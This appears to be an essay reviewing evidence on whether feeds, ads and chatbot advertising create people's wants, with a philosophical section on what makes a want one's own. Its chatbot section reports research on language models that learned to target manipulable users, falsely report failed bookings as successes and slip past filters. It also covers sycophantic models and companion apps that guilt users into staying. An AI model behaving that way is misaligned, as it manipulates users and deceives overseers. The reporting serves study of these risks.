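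Other researchers have designed rankings that reduce affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to apply five alternative rankings to people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. Some favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from credible sources. Over six months, among 9,386 users, the rankings taken together narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. In the United States, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, and time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes.

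The effect was small and barely reached statistical significance. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Even so, the result suggests that a feed can change how people feel about each other if someone designs it to. All three experiments could have missed effects that spread between people, because each participant's friends mostly kept their usual feeds.

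### Ratings and advertisements

The argument about manufactured wants is mainly about things people buy, watch and use, so studies of political opinions test it only indirectly. Some of the earliest experiments on recommender systems tested it more directly. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) showed people a system's rating of a television programme and asked for their own rating straight after they had watched it. People's ratings moved towards the one they had been shown. This is called anchoring, a tendency for people's judgments to drift towards a number they have just seen. The effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the system's rating. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so simply seeing a number can't explain it.

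The experiments took place in a laboratory and measured ratings within minutes of viewing. A changed rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed want. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four may settle on four after seeing a 4.5, without being any keener to watch the next episode. The same group later studied how much people would pay in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018). Their *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) describes earlier findings that recommendations influence economic behaviour as well as ratings. These findings make it less likely that recommendations only change how people use a rating scale, though a person's willingness to pay can also rise because she believes the product is better.

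*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who learn their own tastes from experience. Their valuations shift, and can look inconsistent, even though their underlying tastes stay the same. Whoever chooses what they experience can speed up this learning or distort it. In the model, people learn most when they try goods one at a time. When goods come in bundles, a pleasant surprise from one can raise their opinion of another that they already overrated. A streaming service that leads someone to discover jazz may thus have revealed a taste she already had. If the service always packages jazz with something else, though, she may come away with a false idea of what she likes.

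Economists who study advertising usually look at sales. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands and found mostly small effects. This counts against the idea that ordinary advertising creates wants on a large scale, at least for established brands. The result is weaker evidence about ads that a platform picks for each person. Even when an ad has a large effect on sales, it is hard to infer its effect on wants. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that an ad may increase purchases by saving people a search for something they already wanted, or by persuading them to buy something they didn't need.

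Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared Facebook users who saw almost no ads on the site with users who saw ads as usual. Since 2013, Meta has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of users, starting on the day they join. In 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 people from the two groups across 13 countries. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and some of those who accepted received the money if they stayed away. The researchers estimated that half of the people without ads would accept $31.95, and half of those with ads would accept $31.04. The difference is not statistically significant, and the survey was large enough to detect a gap of $3.18 reliably.

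This suggests that ads have little effect on how much users value Facebook, or that their harms and benefits roughly cancel out. Four of the seven authors work at Meta, though random assignment and real payments limit how much this could have affected the result. The experiment did not measure what people wanted to buy. Someone might value Facebook at $31 with or without ads, yet want new running shoes only if they had seen the ads.

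### When the feed learns and the user stays the same

When a feed's users keep watching more after an experiment ends, the reason may be that the experiment gave the system more information about what they already liked, rather than that it changed them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found evidence for this explanation in a campaign meant to help people sleep.

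One of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign for a week in 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and that they should go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping once a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the users with raised scores received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others.

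The campaign backfired. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% in the group with the boosted clips, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Overall use then stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, long after the platform stopped boosting the clips.

Luo and colleagues think that users' tastes never changed and that the system had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. Because it seldom showed them celebrity videos, it had little data to correct its estimate. The reminders happened to provide that data. Users responded well, so the system updated its estimate of their interests and kept showing them more videos of the kinds they enjoyed.

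To test the explanation, they split viewing in each category of video into two parts:

$$\text{videos watched} = \text{videos shown} \times \text{share of shown videos watched}$$

Suppose a feed shows a user 20 gaming videos a day and she watches 5. Some weeks later, she watches 7 a day. If the feed now shows her 28, she is still watching a quarter of them, and only the feed has changed. If it still shows her 20, she is watching 35%. She may have come to like gaming videos more, but the system may also have become better at choosing them for her.

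After the campaign, categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in its fans' feeds tended to make up a larger share of the videos shown, and less related categories a smaller one. People also watched a higher proportion of the videos they were shown in almost every category, but the increase was not concentrated in the related ones. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become keener mainly on related videos. The general increase fits better with a system that had become better at matching videos to people.

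The evidence is suggestive but does not rule out a change in the users. Luo and colleagues concede that the friendly clips may have made people like the platform more in general, although they did not watch more live streams, which a different part of the platform supplies. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest shift towards celebrity videos among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of them. The estimates are consistent with this, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. Habit is another possible explanation. People who stayed up later for a week may have kept doing so, and late-night viewers may watch a different mix of videos. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, but a habit of watching later could change those patterns.

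The same doubt applies to any lasting change in clicks or viewing time. Researchers could settle it by giving both groups the same feed afterwards, chosen by a system that had not learned from the experiment. Any remaining difference would then come from the people rather than the feed. Without a step like this, even a huge experiment can fail to settle the question. To check their model of viewing at Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues showed about a million users in each of eight groups more of one kind of title, such as series instead of films, for five weeks. This design can measure how much recommendations steer choices while users are seeing them, but it can't show what people would choose after the recommendations stopped.

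This objection applies less to the results from X, because a system can't change what someone tells a polling firm just by learning more about her. It would have to show her something that changes her mind.

### Belief, behaviour and want

An ad can change a belief, a behaviour or a want, and often changes more than one. Someone who has wanted a sofa for months might see an ad for a cheap one nearby, realise she can afford it and buy it, but she wants a sofa no more than she did before. If the ad makes a person who was happy with his old sofa want a new one, it has changed what he wants, even if he never buys one. Most experiments measure whichever of belief, behaviour or want is easiest to record.

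| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Closest to | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy priorities | Want | New beliefs about crime or prices |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on Trump and Ukraine | Belief | Initial differences between users of the two feeds |
| Guess and colleagues | Political knowledge and attitudes | Belief | Earlier exposure had already done its work |
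| Stray and colleagues | Warmth towards each party | Feeling | Chance, since the effect was small |
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Ratings just after viewing | Want | A changed use of the scale |
| Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman | Sales | Behaviour | Better information about products |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Price of giving up Facebook | Want, but for Facebook | Costs and benefits of ads cancel out |
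| Zielnicki and colleagues | Viewing during the experiment | Behaviour | Prominence on the screen |
| Luo and colleagues | Time on the app and videos watched | Behaviour | The system learned |

A direct test of premise 2 would ask people what they want some time after the influence has stopped and away from the platform that exerted it. Meta has users whose feeds have never carried ads, so researchers could run part of this test by asking them, and a matching group whose feeds do carry ads, what they would like to own. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that ads shape wants. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they don't, because people without ads in their feeds still see ads elsewhere and have friends who tell them what to buy.

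## Chatbots, companions and advertising in conversation

A chatbot writes for one reader at a time and can answer her objections, whereas a feed can only choose among posts and videos that already exist. She also tells the chatbot things that scrolling would not reveal, such as why she dislikes her flat or what she could spend on a holiday. These details make persuasion easier and give sellers an earlier view of what she might come to want.

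### A market in intentions

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of Cambridge predicted in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that companies would build a market on such conversations. The blog Conversable Economist reprints their main example. Advertisers can buy a person's attention now or reserve it for later, for example by booking a billboard for next month. In an intention economy, they would bid on what she is likely to want. An assistant might ask whether she has thought about seeing a film tonight. Or it might wait until she mentions feeling overworked and offer to book the ticket they had talked about. It would choose the moment and the wording to suit her vocabulary, age, politics and taste for flattery.

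The example combines selling signals of what people are about to want with selling the chance to steer them. A cinema that learns she wants to see a film and offers her a ticket is responding to a desire she already has. But if the assistant suggests a film because a cinema outbid a gym, she may want to go only because of the auction. Chaudhary and Penn think the steering could extend to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An assistant might persuade her that she ought to be someone who goes out more, and she would then buy tickets.

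Chaudhary and Penn had little evidence that a market for intentions existed, and they called the intention economy more aspiration than reality. The early signs listed in the University of Cambridge's announcement include OpenAI's request for data expressing human intentions and Apple's tools for predicting what a user might do next in an app. Neither involves selling intentions. Such a market would also probably not be fundamentally new, according to Conversable Economist, since Vance Packard described how business and the media manipulate wants in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957.

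### Advertising in assistants at the end of 2026

A little over a year after that paper appeared, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. By October 2026 it was extending them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* gives an analyst's estimate that about 60,000 were active early that month, so many had apparently tried the ads and stopped. In August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $1 billion a year, less than Meta earns from advertising in two days. OpenAI's goal for 2030 is $100 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

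OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says that the system chooses ads by considering the "context and intent" of the current conversation, the text of the ad and the advertiser's bid. If the user leaves personalization on, the system can also use her past chats and what ChatGPT has stored in its memory about her. If she turns it off, the system still uses the current conversation. Advertisers never receive the chats, only totals such as views and clicks, but they can describe the kinds of conversation in which their product might be relevant. In its guidance for advertisers, OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

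OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Separate software selects the ads, which appear below the answer with a label, and the chat model has no access to them unless the user shares one with it. Subscribers above the cheapest paid plan see no ads, nor do accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors, and the company keeps ads away from conversations about health or politics. OpenAI also promises, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. If it keeps that promise, ChatGPT lacks one of the main incentives behind engagement-driven feeds. Outsiders would find that promise hard to check, but they can see the ad labels, which AdExchanger reports have become less conspicuous. Early ads sat in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, while the latest have no box and a label off to the side.

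OpenAI describes the ads to users as a way to discover useful products. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), it offers marketers a chance to be present in moments that "spur discovery, shape decisions, and lead to purchase". Both descriptions can be true of the same ad. Someone who asked for recipes and wanted nothing more may still be glad to learn about meal kits.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has been testing Sponsored Agents, which open a separate, labelled chat with a business's own agent when the user clicks on an ad. The furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*. Another new feature can rewrite an ad's headline to fit the conversation, as CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports.

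Google and Meta set different limits. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and Meta AI is the assistant in Meta's apps.

| | ChatGPT | Google Search and AI Mode | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Below the answer | Beside the answer or inside its list of recommendations | On Meta's platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram |
| What the system uses | The current chat and, with personalization on, past chats and memory | The question, the answer's context and the user's interests | Chats with the assistant, alongside other activity |
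| Talking to the advertiser | Sponsored Agents, in testing | A "brand agent" inside the ad | Ads that lead to WhatsApp |

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes formats in which ads and answers are hard to tell apart. If someone asks how to make her house smell like a spa, Gemini, Google's language model, can write an ad for that exact question, along with an explanation of the product that Google calls independent. When AI Mode lists the best language apps for a trip, a labelled ad can appear in the list. Google has said that people click on sponsored products in these lists about as often as on unpaid ones, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. This may be because the ads are just as relevant, or because people don't notice the labels.

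Google is also starting to test ads in AI Mode for people who connect apps such as Gmail. According to a new help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, Google may use summaries of and inferences from those apps to inform the ads, but won't base ads directly on the inbox. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads* reports that a question in AI Mode currently earns Google less than an ordinary search. Google's chief business officer argued that many of these questions come from people at an early stage of research. Such people are less ready to buy, but an ad can do more to shape what they end up wanting.

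Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalize feeds and ads in most regions since December 2025. In an example from Meta (2025), someone who chats about hiking might start to see hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta excludes some topics from ad targeting, including health, religion and politics. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reports that Meta also planned to personalize the assistant's replies using what other businesses tell Meta about a person.

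The trade in signals therefore exists, at least in the sense that advertisers can pay to reach people based on what they have just said they mean to do. The trade in steering only partly exists so far. Google sells places in lists of recommendations, and both Google and OpenAI let advertisers' agents talk to customers, but none of the three companies offers to change its assistant's own advice for a fee.

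### When the reward is the user's approval

An assistant can also learn to influence its users without an advertiser being involved. If it is trained on its users' ratings, it can score higher by giving better answers or by influencing the people who rate them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-like chats and travel booking. The models learned to encourage users' harmful habits and to report that failed bookings had succeeded. In some runs, only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving properly with everyone else.

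Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. A good answer wins approval from 70% of users in each group, while a manipulative answer wins it from 95% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others. Giving everyone good answers gets 70% approval overall, manipulating everyone gets 21.5%, and manipulating only the susceptible users gets 70.5%. Training favours the last policy, but a company tracking average approval would see it rise by half a percentage point and probably take that for a small improvement.

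Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation that got past the filter. Like the simulations of feeds, the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would reward such behaviour.

Real users rewarded flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update praised poor ideas and validated people's anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went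 ahead because the usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

The ratings were genuine, but people had approved of single answers and were never asked whether they wanted an assistant that flattered everybody. Flattery can therefore inflate the record of what people want without changing what they want.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports signs of a longer-lasting effect. The 11 language models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a developer who trains a model on ratings or repeat use will get more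 flattery.

One response is to learn each user's preferences separately. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging many people's ratings produces a reward that suits nobody well and is easy to game. She wants models to keep learning from each user's ratings and corrections, and from signals such as engagement. She considers psychological manipulation a real danger, but thinks developers can manage it by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone. Such limits would probably stop a model from encouraging drug use, but it is less clear that they would stop it from making users fonder of it. In the model of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system earned more reward by changing what he approved of, and a system that tracks one person's approval closely has more opportunity to do the same.

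### Companions that make it hard to leave

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Their makers have a direct reason to want long conversations and returning users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells across six popular apps and found that the chatbot responded to 37% of them with an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. It might tell users they were leaving too soon, hint at something they would miss, or describe itself grabbing their arm.

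The researchers then tested the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative farewell, people engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as after an ordinary one. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and some were writing back to complain. An app that counts messages would record this as a preference for more conversation. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company planning for the long term might avoid the crudest ones.

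A month-long experiment comes closer to showing a new want. In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues report randomized trials with 3,532 people, using chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people at first but became less appealing over four weeks, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. The researchers found no benefit to psychological or social health.

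The result concerns what people said they wanted, so it avoids the problem with counting messages. These were not quite manufactured wants, because no company profited from them. But a company that charged for companionship could have produced the same change and profited from it.

### How strong the effect is

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion among 3,160 people by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it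 by 21.

The difference between 1 and 21 suggests that a conversation devoted to persuasion can do far more than scattered remarks, even when the listener knows its purpose. Companies' safeguards for advertising mostly address concealment. Labels and separate chats make it clear to the user that somebody is selling to her, but in this experiment the open attempt was the effective one, and a Sponsored Agent is more like that attempt than like the covert chatbot. The comparison is limited because the covert chatbot could argue only when the economic policy came up, which may seldom happen in eight weeks of ordinary use, while shopping comes up more often.

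We can't infer much about wants for goods from either experiment. The donation experiment comes closer because people gave up real money, but someone may give because a conversation reminded her of a cause she already cared about. "Nearly three times" is also relative to canvassers, so it doesn't show how much money the AI raised. If a canvasser raised an extra 50 cents per person, the AI would raise about $1.50. The effect on consumer wants could be larger or smaller than the effect on opinions about economic policy. It could be larger because a person's party and friends may reinforce her political views but probably not her choice of kettle. It could be smaller because she has to spend money to buy a kettle but not to change her mind about a policy.

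A few researchers have directly tested hidden product promotion. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave some of their 179 participants a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its answers. People had trouble noticing the ads and preferred the answers that contained them. These results don't show whether anyone wanted the products.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people pick an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with the search engine, which gave these books better placement, and 61% of the time with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Most people did not notice the steering, and adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it.

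This is a much larger effect than most advertising studies find, and it took only one conversation. But the books were free, and everyone had come to choose one. A chatbot that can change which book someone chooses has not necessarily made her want a book, and it may not be able to make her buy one. Advertisers have so far seen little sign of such influence on purchases. According to Digiday, one media buyer said ChatGPT ads mostly haven't paid off, though nearly all of them were ordinary ads below the answer, which users could not converse with.

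## What makes a want a person's own

According to Premise 3 of the argument, a want that somebody made for profit lacks the standing that justified counting wants. If so, the owner of a chatbot that steers people towards sponsored e-books settles nothing by saying that every customer wanted the book she ended up with. One way to defend the premise is to say that such a want isn't the customer's own. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what makes a want someone's own, mostly in work on autonomy, or self-government, and they have proposed tests that rule out different wants.

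Four invented people illustrate the disagreement. Nadia scrolls through short videos past midnight and wishes she would stop. Tom had never watched darts until a feed showed him a clip, detected that he lingered, and kept showing him more. He now follows every tournament, pays for a streaming package and is delighted with his hobby. Ines wanted to be a doctor, could not get into medical school, and now says that medicine never interested her. Ruth loves poetry because a teacher made her class learn it by heart. Tom's want is the most clearly manufactured of the four, because the platform caused it and profits from it, and he would not otherwise have had it.

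### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test of whether a want is a person's own in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). As teaching notes from Pomona College explain his terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but does not want to take the drug. If he also wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traced second-order desires and volitions to people's ability to observe their own feelings as if from a distance and approve or disapprove of them.

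On Frankfurt's account, a want is a person's own if she has a second-order volition in its favour, meaning that she wants it to be the desire she acts on. Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving, and when he gives in, a force other than his own moves him. The wanton addict has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted. He would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but Frankfurt held that he still takes it freely.

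Nadia resembles the unwilling addict, so her want to scroll fails the test. Tom resembles the willing one, so his love of darts passes whatever its source. Ruth passes too. Ines doesn't want to practise medicine and doesn't wish she did, so she has no second-order complaint either. This is awkward for premise 3, because the only want that fails is Nadia's, which she may have had before she opened the app, while the want the feed certainly made passes.

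Some philosophers accept that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt's account with others it calls coherentist. On these accounts, a person's autonomy depends on whether her motives fit her own point of view on what she is doing. For a strict coherentist, it doesn't matter how she came to hold that point of view or whether it is sensible.

A person's second-order desires may not always reflect what she really wants. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, begins with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the wish reflects her true self. Knobe argues that this is not because the wish is a second-order desire, and he reverses the example to make his case. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* uses Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* to raise a difficulty for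 Frankfurt's view. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is married and devout, so he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern. His cold sweats at the thought of losing her are a better guide to what he wants than his reflections are. Similarly, someone who thinks she ought to prefer documentaries may wish she didn't like comedies, even though that taste is just as much her own.

### When somebody manufactures the endorsement

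If Nadia's want to scroll needs the approval of a higher desire, that desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson dismissed this stopping point as "arbitrary", and Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" (both quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Frankfurt then replaced commitment with satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives.

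The regress matters in practice because a company that can make Tom want darts may also be able to make him glad that he does, for instance by showing him videos about how darts fans look after each other. Chaudhary and Penn similarly imagine an assistant that persuades a woman she ought to be someone who goes out more, then sells her tickets. Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction offers no protection here, because a skilful persuader leaves the person with no restlessness.

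One possible response to the regress is to find an attitude that nobody could disown and use it to establish which other attitudes are a person's own. The most likely candidate is the desire to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if this desire lies behind everything a person does, it also lies behind the actions in which she fails to govern herself, so it cannot distinguish them from the actions in which she succeeds. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, distinguishes two other responses. Structural theories, such as Frankfurt's, are based on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural theories are based on how she came to endorse them.

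### Accepting how a want arose

In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington defended advertisers with a version of the endorsement test. He argued that culture gives people most of their desires, and that a desire that started with an advertisement is still the consumer's own if she doesn't repudiate it. Few people who buy an advertised product wish they didn't want it, so he concluded that advertising seldom violates their autonomy.

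Roger Crisp replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that much persuasive advertising works like subliminal suggestion and removes the possibility of decision, which autonomy requires. Suppose a man reads about a sale, goes to the shop and buys a jacket. The notice helped to cause his desire, but he decided for himself whether he liked the colour and could afford the price. Subliminal suggestion would give him the desire without letting him decide. On this view, the buyer's contentment doesn't justify advertising of this kind, since he might be contented only because he doesn't know what happened to him.

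This dispute is partly about facts. If television advertising has the small effects on sales that Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman measured, most advertising still leaves people much to decide for themselves. But Crisp's objection to the endorsement test holds even if only a few advertisements work as he feared.

John Christman built the history of a want into the test itself. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original conditions, from 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

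1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
2. her lack of resistance did not depend, and would not have depended, on anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Ruth might fail the first condition if she hated learning poems by heart and fought the teacher who made her do it. Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a desire if she reflected on it in light of how it came about. Someone can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. By contrast, a revolutionary may be devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she is not autonomous in holding it. To be alienated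 in this sense is to feel the desire as a constraint, almost an outside force, and want to be rid of it, which is stronger than regret.

Christman answers the regress by restricting the conditions of reflection instead of asking for another layer of approval. Reflection doesn't count if it was impaired by intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, or schooling that left little chance to raise questions. The restriction helps only if he can say which influences distort reflection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to do without already assuming an account of autonomy. Three years of darts videos could count as distorting Tom's opinion of darts, or merely as teaching him to enjoy the game.

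Suppose someone tells Tom that the feed pushed darts because he once watched a clip for nine seconds, and that the company has been selling his attention ever since. He may laugh and go back to the semi-final. Another fan with the same history might feel used and lose interest. On Christman's test, Tom's want would then be authentic and the other fan's inauthentic, although a platform manufactured both in the same way for the same profit. Anyone who wanted to discount inauthentic wants would therefore have to ask each person how they felt about the want's history, or guess. Ines, too, might either accept or reject her loss of interest in medicine if she realised that it happened in the week the rejection letter came.

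Asking someone to examine a want could do damage. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Even if she concludes she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shaken. Tom could likewise enjoy darts less after the conversation simply because he had started to examine his enjoyment.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that Christman never makes clear how much alienation disqualifies a want. If any alienation does, the test is as demanding as the one it was supposed to replace. If only deep alienation does, the test is too weak, because Christman describes a deeply alienated person as unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Nadia wishes she would go to bed, but she isn't in that state, so her want to scroll might pass. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous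 unless a specific challenge shows otherwise. That is probably how most people treat their friends, and it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to discount Tom's hobby.

### Defending choices nobody made

Frankfurt and Christman both rely on what people think about their own wants. A group in Sweden led by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested how closely such thoughts match people's choices. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People detected at most about a quarter of the switches. Otherwise they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

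The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2010, they reported a similar experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams, picked one, and then explained why they liked it while they tasted what they thought was the same jam. No more than half of them noticed the secret swap, even when the researchers had switched cinnamon-apple for grapefruit.

Their 2014 study is more troubling for endorsement tests. When people chose again between the same two faces, those who had missed a switch became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Falsely believing that they had preferred it had apparently helped make them prefer it. In 2018, some of the same researchers reported an experiment in which they secretly altered people's answers to a survey of political opinions and asked them to explain the altered answers. People's opinions moved towards the false answers, and the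 effect lasted at least a week.

So a stranger can get someone to give a sincere endorsement, with reasons, in a few minutes. This also weakens Christman's test, since people who can't remember what they chose a moment ago can hardly report how their tastes developed over years. His 2009 version, which Quante quotes, asks how a person would react to an adequate description of that history. This protects the test in principle, but someone else then has to supply that description, and for Tom that would have to be the platform.

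The experiments are only limited evidence against Frankfurt's test. Most people care little which of two strangers looks nicer, and they may hold such preferences too loosely to defend them against a trick. The participants also explained why they liked a face or a jam, but nobody asked whether they wanted to like it, as Frankfurt's test requires. Every night for two years, Nadia has wished to stop scrolling, and a moment's confusion about what she chose would be a strange explanation for that. The experiments are stronger evidence against asking people only once, just after showing them a record of their supposed choices. A platform does something close to this when it labels a row of videos "because you like darts".

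### Whether good reasons could change the want

Approval matters less in reasons-responsive accounts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Ruth's love of poetry fits this condition well, because she can say why one poem is better than another and will change her mind when someone shows her a line she had misread. Tom's want meets it if he would lose interest on learning that the players fix their matches, or would skip a final to attend his daughter's wedding. Nadia would presumably put the phone down for a crying child but not for tomorrow's exam, so whether her want qualifies depends on how wide the range of reasons must be.

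The facts give Ines a good reason to stop applying to medical schools that will never admit her, but no new reason to think that medicine is boring.

A weaker version requires only that a person can evaluate and adjust her motives in light of her other beliefs and wants. If Tom loves darts partly because he thinks watching it will improve his eyesight, he is badly mistaken about the reasons there are to love it. But he may still be reasoning from his own beliefs, which is enough for the weaker version.

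The stronger version, which requires a want to respond to good reasons, seems to rule out some wants that are a person's own. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills his wife because he believes she has been unfaithful. Even if he was too jealous to take in the evidence of her innocence, the killing still seems to be his own act. If so, a want can be thoroughly unreasonable and still belong to the person who has it. The stronger version also creates a problem for officials who count wants. To ignore wants that don't respond to good reasons, they have to decide which reasons are good, but counting wants was supposed to spare them from judging other people's tastes.

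### Sour grapes

Jon Elster gave the standard account of cases like Ines's in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available, and he used the idea to criticize utilitarianism. If people stop wanting what they can't have, a utilitarian who tries to satisfy their wants will see little wrong with keeping it from them.

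Elster did not object when a person sees that an ambition is hopeless and deliberately sets about caring for something else, which he called character planning. The fox's preference changes without his noticing. Elster also separated adaptation from learning. Someone who tries oysters and learns that she likes them will still like them when she can no longer get them, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change back. So if a medical school offered Ines a place tomorrow and her old ambition returned, her indifference was probably sour grapes.

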